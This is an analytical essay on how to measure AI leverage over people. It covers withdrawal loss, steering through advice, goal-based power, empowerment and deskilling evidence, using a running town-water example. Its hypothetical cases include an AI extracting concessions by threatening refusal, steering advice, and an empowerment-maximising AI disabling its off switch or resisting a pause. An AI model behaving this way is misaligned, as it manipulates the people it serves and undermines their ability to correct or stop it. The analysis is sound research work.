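People may do what an AI wants even if they would lose nothing without it. Suppose a town council asks an AI which of two equally good firms, North and South, should repair each burst pipe. Without advice, the council would always choose North, but it follows the AI's recommendation 80 percent of the time, so the AI can steer four-fifths of the contracts to South. If the AI stopped giving advice, the council would go back to North and be just as well off. The AI's withdrawal loss is therefore zero, although its influence is worth a great deal to South.

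*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* proposes a measure of this kind of power. It compares a person's behaviour under advice with the same person's default behaviour, meaning what they would do if there were no adviser:

$$\text{Dev}(x,\varepsilon) = \sup_{\sigma}\, \text{TV}\big(f_x^{\sigma,\varepsilon},\, f_x^{T_0}\big)$$

$x$ is the current state, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of behaviour that follows the advice. Each $f$ describes how much time the process spends in each state and what the person does there, with later periods counting for less. The superscript $T_0$ marks the default, and $\sigma$ is the adviser's rule for choosing messages. Total variation (TV) is the largest difference between the probabilities of any event under the two $f$s, and it lies between 0 and 1. The formula takes the largest TV the adviser could bring about. For the council it is 0.8, because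 the AI can raise South's share from 0 to 80 percent.

This measure uses no information about what the person values. It can therefore detect steering between equally good options, but it cannot distinguish trivial steering from dangerous steering. An adviser that changed which of two identical pens someone used could score as highly as one that changed which medicine they took. The paper accounts for welfare separately, using the value a person can still guarantee whatever the adviser says.

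Influence can also make people worse off without producing a positive withdrawal loss. In the paper's smallest example, a person repeatedly chooses between a hard task worth 1 and an easy one worth 0, and without advice would always choose the hard task. If an adviser recommends the easy task and the person complies 30 percent of the time, they average 0.7 per round, compared with 1 if the adviser were removed. The withdrawal loss is −0.3 if the person cannot help complying. It is zero if they could ignore the advice but don't, because $V_{\text{coop}}$ is calculated using the best policy open to them. The measure therefore doesn't detect any influence that works by leading people to choose worse than they could.

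In the same model, compliance can grow as the adviser's messages build reliance. If each message converts 1 percent of the remaining independent behaviour, and none of the reliance fades, the share of behaviour that follows the advice rises from 0 to about 63 percent after a hundred messages. The model holds the person's unaided abilities constant, but in practice they may also decline, as when someone who follows driving directions for a year can no longer find the way alone. The person is then dependent as well as easily steered, and the withdrawal loss rises.

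Influence can also exist without advice. *A mathematical theory of power* (De Luca, 2024) describes a landowner who makes no decisions and has power only to the extent that the peasants act for the landowner's sake. The landowner cannot threaten to refuse, because the landowner has no choice to make. Similarly, if people obeyed an AI out of loyalty or affection, their withdrawal loss would not reflect that obedience.

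### Votes and agendas

*A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, uses social choice theory to analyse whose agreement is enough to settle a collective decision. Social choice theory is the formal study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a choice by agreeing, and minimal if losing any one member would stop it being decisive. The report proposes tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

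Suppose a council of five members decides by majority. Any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems take over two of the seats, there are still ten minimal coalitions of three, but only one is entirely human. Despite this large change in composition, the three remaining people might decide equally well if the AIs stopped voting, in which case the AIs' withdrawal loss would be zero.

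Moon and Boudreaux distinguish this route, in which AI systems gain decision-making power, from one in which fewer people take part in decisions. They also describe agenda control, in which AI systems shape which options reach the people who decide. If an AI drew up the council's shortlist and left out the option most members would have preferred, people could still hold all five votes. Counting only the votes would not reveal the AI's influence, so any application of the model has to include the stage at which options are selected.

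The report identifies an end state in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Withdrawal loss does not measure how close a society is to that state, because people might be able to run everything themselves and still have no say. But the report also recommends testing whether organisations could restore human decision-making, which requires them to keep the necessary expertise. Such a test comes much closer to measuring what people could attain after a refusal.

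### What each measure needs to know

| Measure | Information needed | Does the size of the stake count? |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal loss | People's goals and options, and what they can attain with and without the AI | Yes |
| Dependence networks, as Bikakis and Caire describe them | Each agent's goals and abilities | No |
| Grossi and Turrini | The possible moves, and each player's ranking of the outcomes | No |
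| De Luca | People's payoffs, those of any third parties, and a way to predict play when preferences change | Only relative to the full range |
| Görlach and Motz | Every player's preferences, including the AI's, and a way to predict play when they change | Only relative to a dictator's effect |
| Deviation from default behaviour | What people do unaided, the possible messages and their effects, and how often people comply | No |
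| Moon and Boudreaux | The decision rules and who takes part | No |

Withdrawal loss has a practical advantage for AI systems because it doesn't require knowing what the AI wants. It can represent the power to obtain concessions by threatening to stop something people value, but not power that comes from the ability to do harm, influence over people's choices, or formal authority, unless that power also changes what people could attain after a refusal.

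Such changes may be common. For example, an AI that only advises the council might persuade it to sell the backup control system. The withdrawal loss for the AI that runs the water would then rise from 15 to 40, even though the council would have lost nothing if the adviser had stopped cooperating. Recalculating the loss after the sale would reveal the new dependence, but predicting the sale would require a measure of the adviser's influence.

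## What exactly people lose

So far the withdrawal loss has been a difference in value. The town's residents get 100 a year while the water AI cooperates and would get 60 by running the plant by hand, so they would lose 40. Calculating this requires knowing what the residents want and how much they want it. Researchers who doubt that anyone can know this have proposed measuring other things, such as how many goals people could reach, how far their actions can change the world, or what they could secure even if an AI did its worst. Any of these could replace value in the subtraction, but the choice matters because, by one of them, the residents appear to benefit from a refusal that lowers the value they get by 40 a year.

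### The value of people's actual goals

Let $u$ be the value that people place on each state, and let $\gamma$ be the discount rate. Their attainable utility is then

$$V_u(s) = \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t \ge 0} \gamma^t\, u(s_t) \;\Big|\; s, \pi\Big]$$

The withdrawal loss has so far compared this quantity, but $u$ is hard to find. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, argue that people's preferences change, that behaviour does not uniquely reveal them, and that predictions of them are unavoidably uncertain. Even a correct $u$ can go out of date. Residents who don't want to open a brewery lose nothing today if the AI's refusal would make one impossible, but they may want to open one in ten years.

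### The range of goals people could reach

Heitzig and Potham therefore measure how many goals a person could reach, whichever of them the person happened to have. A goal here is a set of states, such as all those in which the town has clean water at the end of the year. Person $h$'s power in state $s$ is

$$W_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} V^e_h(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

where $V^e_h(s,g)$ is the probability that $h$ would reach goal $g$ by pursuing it, given what $h$ knows, how well $h$ chooses, and how the AI and other people behave. The logarithm expresses the result in bits, and one bit corresponds to a choice between two alternatives. Someone who can reach any of $k$ goals for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits of power, so two goals give 1 bit and eight give 3.

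The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1, so goals that the person can reliably reach count for more. If $\zeta$ is 2, two certain goals contribute 1 each, for a sum of 2 and a power of 1 bit. Four goals that the person has an even chance of reaching contribute ¼ each, for a sum of 1 and a power of 0 bits.

In their later paper, Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, use a discounted probability, so a goal counts for less the longer it takes to reach:

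$$C^g_h(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ satisfies } g \\ 0 & \text{if everything has ended without } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,C^g_h(s')\,] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C^g_h(s)^{\zeta}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma_h$ the person's discount rate. The paper also derives the formula for $I_h$ from explicit conditions. For example, swapping the names of two goals or adding an unreachable goal must change nothing, and a person's power in two unconnected areas of life must add up.

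Because the measure includes a model of how people choose, extra options can reduce a person's power. Suppose someone faces buttons that each lead to a different goal, and makes more mistakes when there are more buttons. Heitzig and Potham calculate that the best number of buttons is about $(e^{\beta}-1)/(\zeta-1)$, where $\beta$ describes how reliably the person chooses. If both $\beta$ and $\zeta$ are 2, the best number is about six, and the person presses the intended button 60 percent of the time. With twenty buttons, that falls to 28 percent.

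We measure a refusal this way by subtracting $I_h$ after the refusal from $I_h$ under cooperation. The 2026 paper uses the same difference to analyse off switches. A person has $y$ bits of power while the AI helps and fewer, $x$, while it is inactive. An AI that tries to keep human power high will usually disable a button that would destroy the AI, since the person's loss would be permanent. It will leave a pause button working unless $y - x$ is too large or the person is too likely to press one of the buttons. An AI designed to protect people's power could therefore have the strongest reason to prevent a pause when they depend on it most. As a possible remedy, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the AI plan as if it had a small chance of turning into a system that acts at random or even minimises human power. The AI would then have a reason to reduce people's dependence on it.

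A more basic limitation is that the measure ignores how much each goal matters. Suppose we list nine goals for the town: drinking water and eight colours of lighting for the fountain. If residents can reach all nine, they have 3.17 bits. They would lose only 0.17 bits if they lost the water, because eight goals would remain, but all 3.17 if they lost the lights, because only one would. We could correct this by treating the lights as a single goal, but deciding which goals to list separately requires some of the judgement about what people value that the measure was meant to avoid.

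### Empowerment and a refusal that seems to help

Empowerment, in its technical sense, requires no list of goals. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 to measure how much an agent's actions can influence later states of the world. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, describe the original version, which we can write as

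$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_n)} \mathbb{I}(A_1,\dots,A_n;\, S_n \mid s)$$

$A_1$ to $A_n$ are the agent's next $n$ actions and $S_n$ is the state that follows them. The mutual information, $\mathbb{I}$, is the number of bits an observer would learn about that state from knowing the actions. It depends on how often the agent takes each sequence of actions, and empowerment is its highest value over all possible frequencies. If every sequence has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable results, so it is zero when every sequence leads to the same result.

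Suppose the water AI lets the residents choose between normal and high pressure and always delivers what they choose. These two distinguishable settings give them 1 bit of empowerment. If the AI refuses, the engineers run the plant with three hand valves, each open or shut, which gives eight settings, or 3 bits. One valve controls the pressure. The other two determine which pipes the water flows through, which nobody in the town cares about. With the valves, the water is fit to drink only 60 percent of the time, whichever setting the residents choose.

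| Quantity | AI cooperates | AI refuses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the residents' goals | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Range of goals (clean water at normal or high pressure, $\zeta = 2$) | 1 bit | −0.47 bits | 1.47 bits |
| Empowerment | 1 bit | 3 bits | −2 bits |

The −0.47 in the table is the base-2 logarithm of 0.72, which is 2 × 0.6². It is negative because the residents now have less power than someone who has only one goal and is certain to reach it. The list of goals used here excludes a failed water supply, an omission that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow.

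The refusal adds 2 bits of empowerment, all from the two valves that nobody cares about. The residents do have more control over the plant than before, but they would still give up as much as 40 a year to prevent a refusal. If we measured their loss by the change in empowerment, we would wrongly conclude that they benefit from a refusal and would concede nothing to prevent one.

The disagreement depends on some outcomes being irrelevant to people's goals. If every outcome is a goal, the two measures in bits are more closely related. Heitzig and Potham show that in that case, a perfectly rational person who makes a single choice has at least as much goal-based power as empowerment if $\zeta$ is 1. This doesn't hold if the person makes mistakes, because mistakes reduce goal-based power but not empowerment.

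### What reaching goals reveals

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues found a more general connection. Suppose an observer knows that a person has one of $N$ equally likely goals and watches what happens. The number of bits the observer learns about the goal is the *goal revelation*. If people usually reach the goals they pursue, and no course of events satisfies two goals at once, the observer can guess that the goal reached was the one pursued. The guess will usually be right, so events must carry a good deal of information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts the observer's error rate into a minimum number of bits:

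$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1), \qquad e = 1 - \frac{2^{I_h(s)}}{N}$$

Here $e$ is the highest error rate consistent with the person's goal-based power, and $h(e)$ is the uncertainty, in bits, about an event that has probability $e$. If $e$ is worse than random guessing, the minimum is simply zero. The complete result is a chain of inequalities:

$$B(s) \;\le\; \mathbb{I}(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathbb{I}(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s)$$

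The second term is goal revelation, where $G$ is the goal and $\xi$ is the sequence of states. The third term is the information the person's actions actually transmit to events. Goal revelation cannot exceed this third term, because the goal affects events only through what the person does. Empowerment is the most information that any actions could transmit. For this result, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues use a version of empowerment that lets people react to events as they unfold and counts the whole sequence of states.

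In the town example, with $\zeta$ set to 1, $B$ and empowerment are both 1 bit while the AI cooperates. The inequalities still hold after it refuses, even though $B$ falls to 0.03 bits and empowerment rises to 3 bits. Being able to reach one's goals guarantees some empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee that one can reach even one goal.

The paper illustrates the same point with an assistant that chooses what a person can control. The person has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. The assistant can offer a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. At each step the person can flip one switch or none, which gives 8 × 8 × 8 distinguishable sequences, or 9 bits. Alternatively, the assistant can let the person move to any of the four goals at any of the three steps. Counting the option of never moving, that gives 13 sequences, or about 3.70 bits. An assistant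 that maximises the person's empowerment will offer the board, and the person will be unable to reach any of the goals.

High goal revelation doesn't guarantee success either. Suppose a person has two equally likely goals, reaches the one they pursue 90 percent of the time, and otherwise gets a result that reveals nothing about their goal. An observer who sees the result learns 0.9 bits about the goal. If someone then swaps the outcomes, so that pursuing each goal delivers the other, the person never gets what they want, but the observer still learns 0.9 bits because the results distinguish the two goals as well as before.

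These examples are deliberately extreme. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also generated 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, in which a person chose among eight actions with five possible outcomes. States with more empowerment generally had more goal revelation, but the same state had the most of both in only 57.8 percent of the environments. The two measures would probably agree less often in practice, because every outcome in this simulation was a possible goal, which left nothing irrelevant to control.

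### What people can guarantee

*Refusal* assumes that the AI does nothing worse than stop. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* drops this kind of assumption and measures a person's power by the value they can secure whatever an adviser says:

$$W_u(x,\varepsilon) = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{\sigma}\, V_u^{\pi,\sigma}(x,\varepsilon)$$

As before, $x$ is the state and $\varepsilon$ is the share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice. The adviser's policy is $\sigma$, and the person picks the policy $\pi$ with the best worst-case result. For the water AI, we can leave out $\varepsilon$ and let $\sigma$ be any policy the AI could follow. The guaranteed value then cannot exceed $V_{\text{refuse}}$, because refusal is one of those policies.

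If the AI could also wreck the pumps, the residents could guarantee themselves only 10 a year, 90 less than they get now. Refusal accounts for 40 of the difference and sabotage for the other 50.

A guaranteed value can also fall when nothing bad has happened. Suppose the adviser in the paper's example of a hard and an easy task always recommends the hard one, which the person would have chosen anyway. The person still gets 1 per round. But if 30 percent of their behaviour follows the advice, they can guarantee only 0.7, because the adviser could start recommending the easy task at any time. The paper connects this to the republican conception of freedom in political philosophy, which holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere with them arbitrarily, even if nobody does.

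The same paper sets four conditions for a measure of power in this setting:

- It must not depend on a probability distribution over goals.
- It must track the ability to change outcomes, not how good the outcomes already are.
- It must be zero if the adviser's messages have no effect, and must match the power of an agent acting directly if the person always complies.
- It must yield, by subtraction, the gap between what the person could attain at the start and what they attain now.

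The guaranteed value meets the last condition. For the third, the paper uses a separate measure, the adviser's ability to change the person's behaviour. It argues that POWER fails the first two conditions and that empowerment fails the last because, as the water example illustrates, bits of influence do not measure what people can attain by their own standards.

Withdrawal loss in terms of actual value does well by these standards. It requires no distribution over goals, it is zero when the AI's cooperation makes no difference, and it is already a difference between two values. It also excludes luck. If a wet year is worth an extra 5 to the residents whether or not the AI works, the 5 appears in both values and cancels out. A single guaranteed value would rise by 5, even though the residents had gained no power.

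### When the losses fall on different people

We have treated the residents as one party, but a total loss of 40 could mean that forty households lose 1 each or that one household with a home dialysis machine loses all 40. In the second case, the AI could extract a lot from that household and nothing from the others.

A sum also lets some people's gains cancel other people's losses. Suppose ten residents have 3 bits of goal-based power each while the AI cooperates. When the engineers run the plant by hand, nine of the residents can adjust their own supply and have 4 bits each. The tenth lives on a hill that the water no longer reaches and has 0. The sum rises from 30 to 36, even though the tenth resident has lost all 3 bits.

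Heitzig and Potham combine people's power in a way that gives more weight to those who have least:

$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

With $\xi$ set to 1, someone with no bits adds 1 to the sum inside the logarithm, while someone with 3 bits adds ⅛. A person's contribution cannot fall below zero, however much power they have, so there is a limit to how much one person's gains can offset another's loss. For the ten residents, $P$ falls from −0.32 to −0.64, so the refusal counts as a loss.

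The 2025 paper sets $\xi = 1$ so that no gain to another person can make up for the loss of someone's last choice between two options. The 2026 paper shows that if everyone starts with 1 bit, this protection holds against gains to at most $2^{\xi} - 1$ other people, which is one person when $\xi = 1$. For example, if three people have 1 bit each, $P$ goes up when one drops to 0 and the other two rise to 3. In a town of 1,000, $\xi$ would have to be about 10 to protect one resident against gains to the other 999. But at that setting, if one resident already had no choice, cutting everyone else's options from eight to four would hardly change $P$. Reporting the largest individual loss alongside the total is simpler and more informative.

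An AI can also help one person at another's expense while it is working as intended. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies this in simulated five-by-five grids with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each walk to their own goals, which reappear elsewhere once reached, while an assistant tries to help the user. The researchers trained the assistant either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and promote it. They counted the bystander as disempowered if the bystander had less empowerment with the trained assistant than with one that acted randomly. They tested 400 random layouts, 100 for each of the assistant's four possible sets of abilities.

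| What the assistant can do | Bystander disempowered: assistant maximises user's empowerment | Bystander disempowered: assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives produced significantly different rates only when the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant focused on the user's goal freezes the bystander to stop them getting in the way, whereas the other assistant's training already allows for a bystander who moves at random. Some of the harm was incidental. One assistant stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode, and another left the bystander trapped in a corner because moving the box would not have helped the user.

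These rates show that the problem can arise easily, but not how common it is outside the simulation. The layout generator placed boxes around the user at the start, so the assistant had an obvious reason to rearrange them. The rates also show how often the bystander lost empowerment, but not how much they lost or whether the loss affected their goals. The researchers estimated the information carried by random actions, which is at most the maximum used in the formal definition.

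Yang and colleagues also tried training the assistant to maximise the sum of both people's empowerment. They tested this in 106 layouts where the original assistant had disempowered the bystander. The new objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent of them and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward. The researchers acknowledge that there is no obvious way to decide how much weight each person should get.

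If an assistant that had been blocking a bystander stopped working, its user would lose and the bystander would gain. A withdrawal loss calculated only for the AI's customers would leave out the bystander's gain. If the calculation included both people, that gain could offset most of the user's loss, so the total could be close to zero even if the user depended heavily on the assistant.

### Matching the quantity to the question

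The range of reachable goals is most useful for decisions that will outlast people's present wishes, such as whether the town should permanently scrap its manual controls. Someone other than the AI or its developer should set the list of goals beforehand, because the list largely determines the result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI rewarded for increasing this kind of power could manipulate the choice of goals.

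Empowerment is useful when an analyst knows how a system responds to people's actions but not what people want from it. A sharp fall in empowerment can indicate that people are losing control, though someone still has to check whether that control was worth having. A safety assessment should include the guaranteed value if the AI could do more damage than it would by stopping.

For leverage through refusal, it is right to subtract the value of people's actual goals because that value determines what they would concede, though it is hard to establish. If the AI can make separate demands of different people, each person needs a separate calculation.

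## Which world to compare with

The withdrawal loss compares people's position while an AI cooperates with their position if it refuses. Other comparisons can give very different figures for the same AI. Suppose that before the town installed its water AI, the engineers ran the plant by hand and the supply was worth 75 a year. They are now out of practice, so running it by hand would yield only 60 a year. They would also need a month to get organised, during which the residents would receive value at a yearly rate of only 20. Suppose too that the contract for the AI's services promises a supply worth 90 a year, which the AI currently exceeds.

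| Comparison world | Yearly value to residents | Shortfall from the present 100 | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever built the AI | 75 | 25 | Has the AI made the town better off? |
| The AI refuses today, before people adapt | 20 | 80 | How badly would a sudden refusal hurt at first? |
| The AI refuses, and people have had time to adapt | 60 | 40 | How much would people go on losing? |
| The AI does the worst it can, such as wrecking the pumps | 10 | 90 | How much damage could it do? |
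| The AI does exactly what it owes | 90 | 10 | At what point would it be doing less than it owes? |

Leverage through refusal depends on the two rows in which the AI refuses. The gain of 25 over the past may be a good reason to have installed the AI, but declining the AI's demand would not bring back the earlier situation. The shortfall of 90 includes sabotage, so it doesn't measure the effect of refusal alone.

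These figures also depend on who or what refuses, so an analyst has to decide that first. If one running copy of the AI stopped, the town could start another within minutes and would lose almost nothing. If every copy of the model refused, the engineers would have to take over. If the company that provides the model withdrew all its services, the engineers might also lose the software they use to order spare parts, and manual running could yield less than 60.

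### How the loss grows with the length of a refusal

A loss rate of 80 is twice as high as one of 40, but in the town it lasts for only a month. To combine the two, let $v(t)$ be the yearly rate at which residents receive value once the refusal has lasted for time $t$, assuming that they respond as well as they can. If we ignore discounting, the loss from a refusal of length $T$ is

$$L(T) = \int_0^T \big(100 - v(t)\big)\,dt$$

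| Length of refusal | Total loss | Average loss per year |
|---|---|---|
| One week | 1.5 | 80 |
| One month | 6.7 | 80 |
| One year | 43.3 | 43.3 |
| Five years | 203.3 | 40.7 |

Reporting several points on this curve is better than reporting a single figure, because the length of the refusal can change which service matters most. Suppose another AI plans the maintenance of the town's pipes, and nobody else can do it. If that AI refused, nothing would go wrong for a year, but burst pipes would then cost the residents 60 a year. Its refusal would therefore cost nothing in the first year, compared with 43.3 for the water AI's. But after a little more than three years, the maintenance AI's refusal would have cost more than the water AI's.

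The relevant length of time depends on how long a refusal could last. If the operators could restore an older version of the water AI within a week, the residents would give up at most 1.5 to avoid a refusal. If they also had a week's water in storage, they would have no reason to concede anything. Advance notice also reduces the loss. With a month's warning, the engineers could get organised while the AI was still working, and the loss over the first year would fall from 43.3 to 40.

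The curve also depends on how long people *expect* the refusal to last. Suppose a contractor offers to restore a supply worth 90 immediately for a one-off fee of 10. This is cheaper than manual running only if the refusal lasts longer than about 2.7 months. Residents who expect the AI to resume work next week will turn the contractor down and lose more than necessary if the refusal continues. Anyone estimating $L(T)$ should therefore state whether people know $T$ in advance.

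Even the lasting loss of 40 a year may not be permanent. If the engineers regained their old skills by running the plant every day, manual operation would again yield 75 and the loss would fall to 25 a year. How long this would take is also important in judging the town's dependence.

### Why the past is the wrong measure of leverage

Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, distinguishes two of these comparisons in a model of bargaining between humans and AI. The model treats all the AI systems in use, including copies, as one party. The *no-interaction baseline* is what a party would have if the two had never dealt with each other. Biologists use this standard when they call a relationship between two species a mutualism, meaning that both do better than they would alone. The *disagreement point* is what a party gets if bargaining fails. For humans,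 Mohseni relates the two by

$$d_H = (1-\delta)\,b_H$$

where $b_H$ is the no-interaction baseline, $d_H$ is the disagreement point, and $\delta$ is the fraction of the baseline that humans lose if bargaining fails. In the town, once people have adapted, $b_H$ is 75 and $d_H$ is 60, so $\delta$ is 0.2.

Mohseni attributes $\delta$ to conflict, or to competition in which AI systems outbid people for land, energy and materials. In the town, the cause is that the engineers are out of practice. If the AI would also wreck the pumps, $d_H$ would be 10 and $\delta$ would rise to about 0.87. Since $\delta$ can combine the effects of refusal and active harm, one must separate them before using it to measure leverage through refusal.

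People can reasonably accept an agreement that leaves them worse off than they were before the AI. Suppose the water AI demands a concession that leaves the residents 30 a year worse off. If they accept, they have 70, which is more than the 60 they would get by running the plant themselves but less than the 75 they had before the AI. Someone who measured leverage by the 25 they gained since the AI arrived would wrongly predict that they would refuse.

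That mistake can also go the other way, because the fallback can improve as well as deteriorate:

| State of the town | Value before the AI | Value after a refusal | Gain over the past | Withdrawal loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers still in practice | 75 | 75 | 25 | 25 |
| Engineers out of practice | 75 | 60 | 25 | 40 |
| No engineers left | 75 | 0 | 25 | 100 |
| Backup control system installed | 75 | 85 | 25 | 15 |

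The gain over the past is the same in every row, so we can't use it to tell whether the town is becoming more dependent. The withdrawal loss is a poor measure of how much good the AI has done. If the provider advertised that its AI was worth 40 a year to the town, 15 of that would come from the decline in the engineers' skills.

The no-interaction baseline is harder to define for the AI, because it would not exist if people had never built it. Mohseni uses what the AI could achieve from now on with all the resources and no human contribution. Mohseni does not claim that the no-interaction baseline is the right standard for judging the relationship. An agreement that gave the residents 76 a year would leave them better off by that standard, but it could still unfairly divide what the AI makes possible.

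*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* likewise measures a person's loss against what they could have attained alone at the start, before meeting the adviser. Its model holds unaided abilities constant, so applying it to the town would mean assuming that the engineers could still deliver 75. The paper also considers two safeguards, a cap on how much of a person's behaviour follows the advice and a periodic wipe of the adviser's memory. Neither would prevent abilities from declining through disuse.

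### Evidence that skills fade

Some of the best-known evidence that AI can erode skills comes from colonoscopy. Doctors examine the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and a common measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen, then switched it on or off according to the date.

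The researchers compared examinations done without the tool in the three months before and the three months after its introduction. The doctors found an adenoma in 28.4 percent of the earlier examinations (226 of 795) and 22.4 percent of the later ones (145 of 648). The 95 percent confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for the patients' age and sex.

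During the later period, the doctors also performed 734 examinations with the tool and found an adenoma in 25.3 percent of them. That is about 3 points higher than their rate without the tool in the same months, but about 3 points lower than their rate before it arrived. If both differences were real, taking the tool away would cause a loss even though introducing it had brought no gain. But the samples are too small to reliably distinguish either difference from chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that randomised trials may have overstated the benefits of such tools because exposure to AI may also have worsened the unassisted work of the doctors in those trials.

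The fall in unassisted performance may have other causes. The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool, and *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, points to possible seasonal variation and changes in the mix of patients. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which allowed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The two centres that started with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, as one would expect if chance had raised their initial rates. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

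It is also unclear how long such an effect would last. The doctors were still using the tool on other days, and Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on such systems may become less motivated and focused without them. After a permanent refusal, attention might return soon, but lost ability might take much longer to rebuild. The study is therefore better evidence about the first days of a refusal than about the lasting loss.

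A later study in Norway found no statistically significant decline after doctors stopped using AI altogether. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after their use of AI. The study measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more. Between the periods before and after AI use, this share fell from 28.3 to 27.2 percent among experienced doctors and rose from 31.9 to 36.3 percent among less experienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant, and the apparent improvement among the less experienced doctors almost disappeared after adjustment for differences between the examinations.

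This result is reassuring, but it does not rule out a moderate loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall to about 23 percent. Three of the seven less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The less experienced doctors might also have improved through practice without AI, so comparing their later performance with their earlier performance cannot show whether using AI slowed their learning. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a different colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, also presents that study's results as reassuring.

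People may also lack a skill because they never learned it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024; published in a journal in 2025) tested this in school mathematics. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, the randomised trial took place over four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023, with nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes at a large high school in Turkey. Some students practised with ordinary ChatGPT, some with a version that gave hints without revealing the answer, and some without AI.

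According to KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests*, the students with ordinary ChatGPT solved 48 percent more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17 percent worse on a later test of the topic. Those with the version that gave hints solved 127 percent more than the students without AI and did about as well as them on the test. An AI's design may therefore partly determine how much people depend on it.

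The 17 percent is the difference between a world where students lose the AI and one where they never had it. We cannot add it to the 48 percent to get the loss from withdrawal, because the practice problems and the test were different tasks. The trial also covered only a small part of the course at one school, and its results do not show how quickly the students could have caught up.

Knowledge at Wharton, published by the business school where several of the researchers work, reports that students who used AI were too optimistic about their learning. Such optimism could harm people in a dispute with an AI. For example, residents who still believed that manual operation would yield 75 would wrongly reject a demand that took 30 a year from them.

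### Baselines from research on side effects

Researchers who want AI agents to avoid needless damage also have to choose a comparison world. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty for side effects from the agent's reward at each step:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the reward for doing the task, $d$ measures how far the actual state departs from the baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The researchers trained simple agents in small simulated grids to test how different baselines affect the agents' behaviour.

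With a *starting-state* baseline, the researchers compare the present with the situation when the agent began. In one simulation, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, nobody can restore the starting state, so the agent can incur a penalty for a change it did not cause. The researchers tried three measures of change, and with two of them the agent learned to take the sushi off the belt, a behavior they call interference.

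We can make a similar mistake when measuring dependence. Suppose silt has built up in the river since the AI arrived, so that even engineers in full practice could now deliver only 65 by hand. If we compared the present 60 with the original 75, we would blame the AI for a decline of 15, though the silt caused 10 of it. If developers penalised the AI whenever manual running fell below its original standard, the AI would also have a reason to stop an elderly engineer from retiring.

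An *inaction* baseline is the present as it would be if the agent had never acted. This avoids blaming the agent for changes that would have happened anyway, but it can cause what Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In their example, a vase will break when it reaches the end of a conveyor belt, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. Since the vase breaks in the baseline, an intact vase counts as a side effect. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected the reward, and put it back on the belt.

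Offsetting comes from rewarding an agent according to the comparison, so it isn't a problem if we only want to measure leverage. But an inaction baseline would still include benefits the AI has already provided. Suppose the water AI once prevented a flood that would have left the plant worth only 30 a year today. The town is then 70 a year better off because of the AI. If the AI refused to cooperate now, the town would still lose 40 a year once people had adapted, because the AI cannot undo its past flood protection.

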